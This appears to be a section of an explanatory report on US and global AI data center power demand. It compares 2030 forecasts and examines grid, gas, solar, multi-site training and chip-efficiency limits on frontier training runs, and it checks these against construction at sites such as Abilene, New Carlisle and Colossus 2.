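### How much of the growth has already happened?

In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW, three times the white paper's starting figure. It added up the rated power of the chips sold by five manufacturers, then multiplied the total by 2.5 to cover servers, cooling and other equipment.

Most of the difference appears to come from growth. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's AI computing power tripled during 2025 to the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. That implies about 6.7 million at the start of the year, which would need 10 GW at the white paper's 1,500 watts each. The newer multiplier of 2.5 allows 1,750 watts for each 700-watt H100, which raises the total for the same chips to 11.7 GW. The new method therefore adds about 17%, and growth during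 the year accounts for the remaining increase of roughly 2.6-fold. OpenAI disclosed similar growth, with its data center capacity rising from 0.6 to 1.9 GW in 2025.

Not all of those 30 GW were in use, because newly sold chips take time to install. About 24 GW was running at the end of 2025 if installation takes three months, or about 18 GW if it takes six. The installed-chip route would have reached 16 GW by then, so actual growth was ahead of it, though perhaps not by much.

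Reaching 100 GW worldwide by the start of 2030, and so 50 GW in the United States, would now take annual growth of 35% starting from 30 GW, or 54% starting from 18 GW. The original forecast required 58%. The lowest spending route already looks out of date, since hyperscalers increased their investment by about 70% in 2025 and planned similar growth for 2026. But Epoch AI warns that AI investment, which is approaching $1 trillion a year, may not keep growing so quickly after 2026.

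### Later forecasts for 2030

Newer forecasts are mostly higher, but many of them cover all data centers, not just those running AI.

Ostrovsky calculates that US AI data centers could need 100 GW by the end of the decade if the trend continues, twice the white paper's headline figure. If the United States had half of the 30 GW at the end of 2025, reaching 100 GW in four years would take growth of about 60% a year.

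BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, expects demand from all US data centers to reach about 118 GW by 2030. Walton (2026) reports in *BNEF chip-based model pegs US data center demand at 207 GW* that BloombergNEF's model starts from chips, as some of the white paper's methods do.

| Forecast for 2030 | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| EPRI's 2025 white paper | AI power capacity in the US | 30–70 GW |
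| Ostrovsky | Power demand of US AI data centers | Up to 100 GW |
| EPRI's 2026 scenarios | IT power of all US data centers, including cryptocurrency mining | 56–132 GW |
| BloombergNEF, reported by Walton | Power demand of all US data centers | 118 GW |
| Smith and colleagues | Yearly electricity use of all US data centers | 649 terawatt-hours |

EPRI's new scenarios are about 60% higher than those it published in 2024, mainly because developers have announced and started so many projects since then. They also provide a rough check on the 50 GW. EPRI puts US capacity in 2024 at 35 to 44 GW and AI's share of data center electricity at 15% to 25%. If AI had the same share of capacity, other uses took up around 26 to 37 GW. If those uses stay level, the scenarios leave roughly 20 to 105 GW for AI in 2030. The white paper's 50 GW fits within that range, although EPRI's figures exclude cooling.

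BloombergNEF has revised its forecasts even more sharply. In December 2025 it expected US data centers to need 106 GW in 2035, 36% more than it had projected in April. By July 2026 it had raised the forecast another 83%, to 194 GW (James, 2026, *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035*). These revisions show that forecasters expect more demand, not that the demand has arrived, and forecasts that change this quickly could also fall.

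Some estimates from 2025 were higher than the white paper's. Anthropic, an AI developer with an interest in seeing more power built, expected the US AI sector to need at least 50 GW by 2028, two years earlier than the white paper. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technologies, cites a RAND projection of up to 327 GW worldwide by 2030. That is close to the estimate based on chip production if output doubles every year.

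Global forecasts for all data centers tend to show slower growth because they include a large base of older uses. BloombergNEF's *Data Center Power Demand Is Set to Surge, Raising New Climate Challenges* (2026) projects that data centers' electricity use will almost quadruple to 2,354 terawatt-hours by 2035, or 7% of the world's total.

The IEA's latest report, from November 2026, projects that AI data center power demand will double by 2030 (Morales, 2026, *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*). The IEA also identified 93 large "AI factories" with a combined projected capacity of around 50 GW. This total matches the white paper's national figure only by coincidence, because it covers a group of sites. The IEA found that power production and distribution were barely keeping up with the data centers' growth.

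## Could physical limits stop training runs from growing this large?

The forecast of 4 to 16 GW estimates how much power developers would want for one training run if current trends continue. Epoch AI did not model the supply of power in detail, so the forecast doesn't show how much they could get. Epoch AI says in EPRI's white paper that it is unclear whether a 10 GW run would be feasible by 2030, even if the developer spread it over several sites. The median projection is 9.5 GW, so this uncertainty applies to almost half of the simulated outcomes.

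### Four possible limits

A year before *Scaling Intelligence*, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimated the largest training run that each of four inputs could support in 2030. If training compute kept growing fourfold a year, the largest run in 2030 would need about 2 × 10^29 FLOP.

| Input | Largest run possible in 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at one site | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
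| Power across many US sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chip production | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Time (latency) | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

The latency limit exists because some training steps must happen one after another. Each step takes a minimum amount of time, so only a certain number fit into a run, however many chips the developer has. Epoch AI expected developers to reach the power limit first and the chip limit second.

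Epoch AI estimated that a training run in 2030 would need about 6 GW if compute kept growing on trend. It started from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which needed 27 MW to train. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute, but Epoch AI expected chips to be four times as efficient, 8-bit numbers to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need roughly 200 times as much power as Llama's.

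Epoch AI used forecasts by utilities and analysts to estimate how much power a developer could get. These suggested that US data centers could grow from 40 GW to 90 GW by 2030, leaving about 30 GW for AI. The company with the most capacity might have a third of that and use 80% of its share for one run, or about 8 GW. Allowing for uncertainty, Epoch AI put the range at 2 to 45 GW.

The 30 GW estimate now looks low, because the United States may have had half that much by the end of 2025. If AI had 50 GW, the same shares would give 13 GW. But the 80% figure may be too high, because developers spend little of their research computing on final training runs.

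### Why power could run short

Connecting a large data center to the grid can take longer than building it. According to Epoch AI in 2024, a transmission line takes about ten years to complete, a new power plant waits an average of five years to be connected, and a transformer takes up to two years to be delivered. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, from October 2025, reports a wait of more than 55 months for connection requests of 200 MW or more. A developer that applied when the white paper came out would wait until about March 2030.

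Equipment is scarce too. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *The Great Power Up*, lead times for large transformers have grown from months to years, and gas turbines are even harder to get.

Some comparisons exaggerate the problem. *A 'mismatch in timing'* (Arshad, 2026) reports the insurance broker Howden's finding that data center power demand is growing 19% a year and the grid only 2%. But the grid is much larger. Two percent of US generating capacity is about 26 GW, while 19% of the 35 to 44 GW that EPRI estimated for US data centers in 2024 is about 7 to 8 GW. The difficulty is that other customers also need new capacity, and it may not be available where or when a data center needs it.

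People close to the industry describe power as the main constraint. In *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026), Meta engineers Ardestani, Piga and colleagues call it a bigger bottleneck than the supply of AI chips. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the think tank CSIS, starts from a similar view. Both statements fit the IEA's finding in November 2026 that power production and distribution were barely keeping up, though neither is a measurement.

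A single site faces further limits. The largest US power plant, the Grand Coulee Dam in Washington state, can generate about 7 GW, and existing plants have probably committed much of their output to other customers. The most recent US plants above 3 GW took around five years to build. The highest-capacity US transmission corridors carry 6 to 7 GW over long distances. John Ketchum, chief executive of the utility NextEra, said in 2024 that some sites could readily take 1 GW but that 5 GW would "take some work".

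Northern Virginia, the largest data center hub in the country, had 5 GW of capacity across nearly 300 data centers in 2024, and Epoch AI expected about 10 GW by 2030. A 10 GW training site would need as much power as the whole hub was expected to have in 2030. Epoch AI concluded that a single site could likely get 1 to 5 GW by then, which would be enough for only the bottom of the white paper's range.

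### Ways around the shortage

Other work by Epoch AI is more optimistic. In the December 2025 newsletter *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, Anson Ho and three colleagues argue that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. Ostrovsky reaches a similar conclusion, mainly because electricity costs little compared with chips, so a company that can afford the chips can probably afford to power them.

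In Epoch AI's 2024 analysis, an H100 cost about $30,000 and needed 1.7 kilowatts, including its share of other equipment. Building a gas plant with carbon capture to supply that much power would cost around $4,000, and running it would cost another $2,000, for a total of 20% of the chip's price. Epoch AI expected this share to rise to 40% by 2030, because computation per dollar was improving faster than computation per watt. "Scaling Intelligence" assumes that the two improve at similar rates, which would keep the share near 20%. Either way, a developer could pay well above the usual price for electricity without greatly changing the cost of a cluster.

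Developers need power quickly, and the fastest way to get it so far has been to generate it on site, usually with natural gas. xAI brought a 140 MW data center online in 122 days this way. In *US Grid Constraints*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026) expect on-site power to supply well over half of new US data centers from 2028, because the grid cannot add capacity fast enough. They found the shortage of turbines from the two main manufacturers, GE Vernova and Siemens, easier to overcome than many had feared, because other companies began selling engines and fuel cells for on-site power.

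Gas has its own limits. A gigawatt of generation needs a large pipeline, and as of October 2025 Epoch AI knew of no planned AI data center with more than 1 GW of off-grid power. Gas turbines can also pollute the air nearby. Ostrovsky reports that levels of nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate respiratory disease, spiked in nearby neighborhoods after xAI installed turbines in Memphis.

Solar farms are also quick to build. *Why American data centers can't plug in*, an article in the magazine Works in Progress, reports that maximum solar output on the main Texas grid rose from 4 GW in December 2020 to 29.8 GW in September 2025. But solar output peaks around midday, and as solar grew, the value of power at 1 p.m. fell from 93% to 39% of its value in the highest-priced hour. A training run also needs power at night, and batteries typically run down after a few hours.

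Developers could also use the existing grid more fully, since much of it is idle outside the busiest hours. Norris and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the US grid could serve another 76 GW of data centers if those data centers cut their annual electricity use by 0.25%, the equivalent of shutting down completely for 22 hours a year. Even if all 22 hours fell within a 100-day training run, the run would lose less than 1% of its time, and the developer would avoid a wait of several years.

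But the 76 GW is spread across the country, so it would do little for a developer that wants 10 GW in one place. Data centers would also need a reliable way to reduce their load on request. Ostrovsky points out that they would already be doing this if it were easy.

EPRI is testing how data centers might help the grid. In 2024 it launched DCFlex, a project that now includes more than 45 companies, among them Google, Meta and Nvidia. By August 2025, EPRI had started field demonstrations in Lenoir, North Carolina; Phoenix, Arizona; and Paris. A data center can sometimes help the grid while it keeps computing. For example, xAI's Colossus uses grid power when demand is low and switches to its own generators at peak times.

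In later answers about data center growth, EPRI says that the grid can support the growth but that timing is a major challenge. Hyperdimensional's *Out of Thin Air* similarly argues for flexible demand because shortages of transmission lines, transformers and turbines are unlikely to end fully in the next few years. Flexibility and on-site power shorten the wait for power, but *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) reports that local opposition and shortages of skilled workers threaten even prominent projects.

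### Splitting a run among several sites

If no single site can supply enough power, a developer could use several. How well this works depends on how much the sites have to communicate.

During training, a model processes data in batches. After each batch, the chips calculate gradients, which show how to adjust the model's parameters (the numbers it learns). In distributed training, each site can hold a copy of the model and process part of each batch. The sites then have to combine their gradients so that every copy receives the same update.

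Distance slows the exchange of gradients between chips. A signal takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometer of fiber, and a large model's gradients take time to send even over a fast connection. The chips sit idle if they have to wait for the exchange to finish.

Google has trained Gemini models across data centers in more than one metropolitan area, and has reportedly built clusters that link sites 15 to 50 miles apart. In May 2025, Nvidia tested the approach on a model with 340 billion parameters, using two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart.

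In October 2025, Epoch AI worked out what a 10 GW training run would require. Its design would place data centers beside 23 existing gas plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, and connect them with 4,800 kilometers of fiber. The run would train a model with 72 trillion parameters on batches of 1.1 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

To finish in 100 days, the cluster must process each batch in about 4.8 seconds. Epoch AI allowed another quarter of a second per batch for exchanging gradients, which would lengthen the run by five days at most. Signals take 24 milliseconds of that to cross the network. Most of the rest is spent sending the data, which requires connections of 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of the MAREA cable under the Atlantic. The network would cost only about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the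 data centers.

These calculations make a good case that distance alone will not stop a large run, but they do not show that a company could easily build the network. Nvidia's test used two sites, not 23, and Epoch AI accepts that these particular plants probably could not offer so much power. A network with more connections also has more points of failure, and the company would need permits in many states. Epoch AI expects developers to build the largest sites they can and turn to widely distributed training only when they have no better option.

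Training runs could be easier to split across data centers if developers use more reinforcement learning, in which a model can make many of its attempts separately. The design assumes that the whole run is pre-training, which needs constant communication. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that Microsoft, Google and others are already building connected gigawatt-scale data centers.

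### How much more efficient can chips become?

With the chips available in 2025, the 10 GW design would perform 5 × 10^28 operations in 100 days. That is 100 times Grok 4's training compute, but only a quarter of the total expected for 2030 if compute grows fourfold a year. Reaching that total with the same power and time would require chips four times as efficient, which would take about five years if efficiency improves 33% a year.

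The physical limits on chip efficiency leave room for training runs this large. In the 2023 paper *Limits to the energy efficiency of CMOS microprocessors*, Ho and colleagues estimated that processors of the current type could become 50 to 1,000 times as efficient, with a median estimate of 200. They concluded that this technology could support far larger runs if the annual cost of energy were the only concern. The white paper's assumptions require only about a four- to eightfold gain by 2030. Even a 50-fold limit would be about ten years away if efficiency grew 50% a year, and about 15 years away at 30%.

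Progress could still slow before chips reach the limit. From 1950 to 2000, the energy efficiency of computers doubled about every 1.6 years, and since then it has doubled about every 2.6 years. Another slowdown would make power shortages worse, because developers would need more electricity for the same computation.

### What companies have built

Data center construction is a more direct test of whether companies can get the power. According to Epoch AI, the IT power of the largest data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, which is 2.3-fold growth a year. That is slightly faster than the white paper's historical baseline of 2.2-fold but slower than its median forecast of 2.6-fold.

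Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts Anthropic and Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, first in November 2026, with about 1,037 MW of IT power. Epoch AI often infers these figures from cooling equipment visible in satellite images, and expects about 80% of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The order of the top three is therefore uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* ranks xAI's Colossus 2 first by computing capacity.

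The white paper listed planned sites in August 2025, which makes it possible to check how construction has gone since then.

| Site | Plan in August 2025 | IT power in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Abilene (OpenAI) | 1.2 GW in 2026 | 824 MW running |
| New Carlisle (Anthropic and Amazon) | 450 MW in 2025, eventually 2.2 GW | 1,037 MW running, 1,925 MW expected in 2028 |
| Colossus 2 (xAI) | Over 1 GW, no date | 946 MW running, 1,531 MW expected in 2027 |
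| Fairwater Wisconsin (Microsoft) | 1.5 GW in 2027, possibly canceled or delayed | 2,263 MW expected in 2028 |
| Hyperion (Meta) | 1.5 GW by the end of 2027 | 1,632 MW expected in 2028 |

Abilene was close to its target. Adding 20% to 40% for cooling and other loads brings its 824 MW to between 1 and 1.15 GW. Microsoft's site is later than planned but much larger, and Meta's has been delayed slightly. Delays at these projects have been modest so far. Anthropic's prediction that frontier training would need a 5 GW distributed cluster by 2027 looks much too early, since New Carlisle will have less than half that capacity when it is finished in 2028.

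Sites could also draw much more power than the forecast training runs would need. The white paper's growth rates imply that a training run's power demand would rise from 80 MW at the beginning of 2025 to roughly 340 to 570 MW by November 2026. New Carlisle could draw about 1.2 GW including cooling, which is two to four times as much.

Training runs may not have reached 1.2 GW yet, because a single run may not use its whole site and some buildings may not have their chips. If OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra at Abilene, the run's estimated 240 to 300 MW was less than a third of what the site could draw by November, although the site was smaller when the run began.

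Fairwater Wisconsin, the largest site Epoch AI tracks, should be able to draw about 2.7 GW in the second quarter of 2028. The forecast for a single training run at that point is 1.2 to 3 GW, so the site could support most of the range, but only if Microsoft used nearly all of the site's power to train one model.

A single site seems less likely to keep up after that. If the record kept growing 2.3-fold a year, it would reach about 17 GW by the start of 2030, more than twice the capacity of the largest US power plant. Growth from New Carlisle today to Fairwater in 2028 is only about 1.7-fold a year, which would give about 6 GW if it continued. The slower rate may be too low, because Epoch AI tracks only sites where construction has started, and developers can turn empty land into a working data center in under two years.

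OpenAI's Stargate project shows what spreading a training run across several sites might involve. In April 2026, Epoch AI projected that Stargate's seven US sites would have more than 9 GW in total by 2029. To train one model at the median forecast of 9.5 GW, OpenAI would have to link all seven and use almost all of their capacity for that run.
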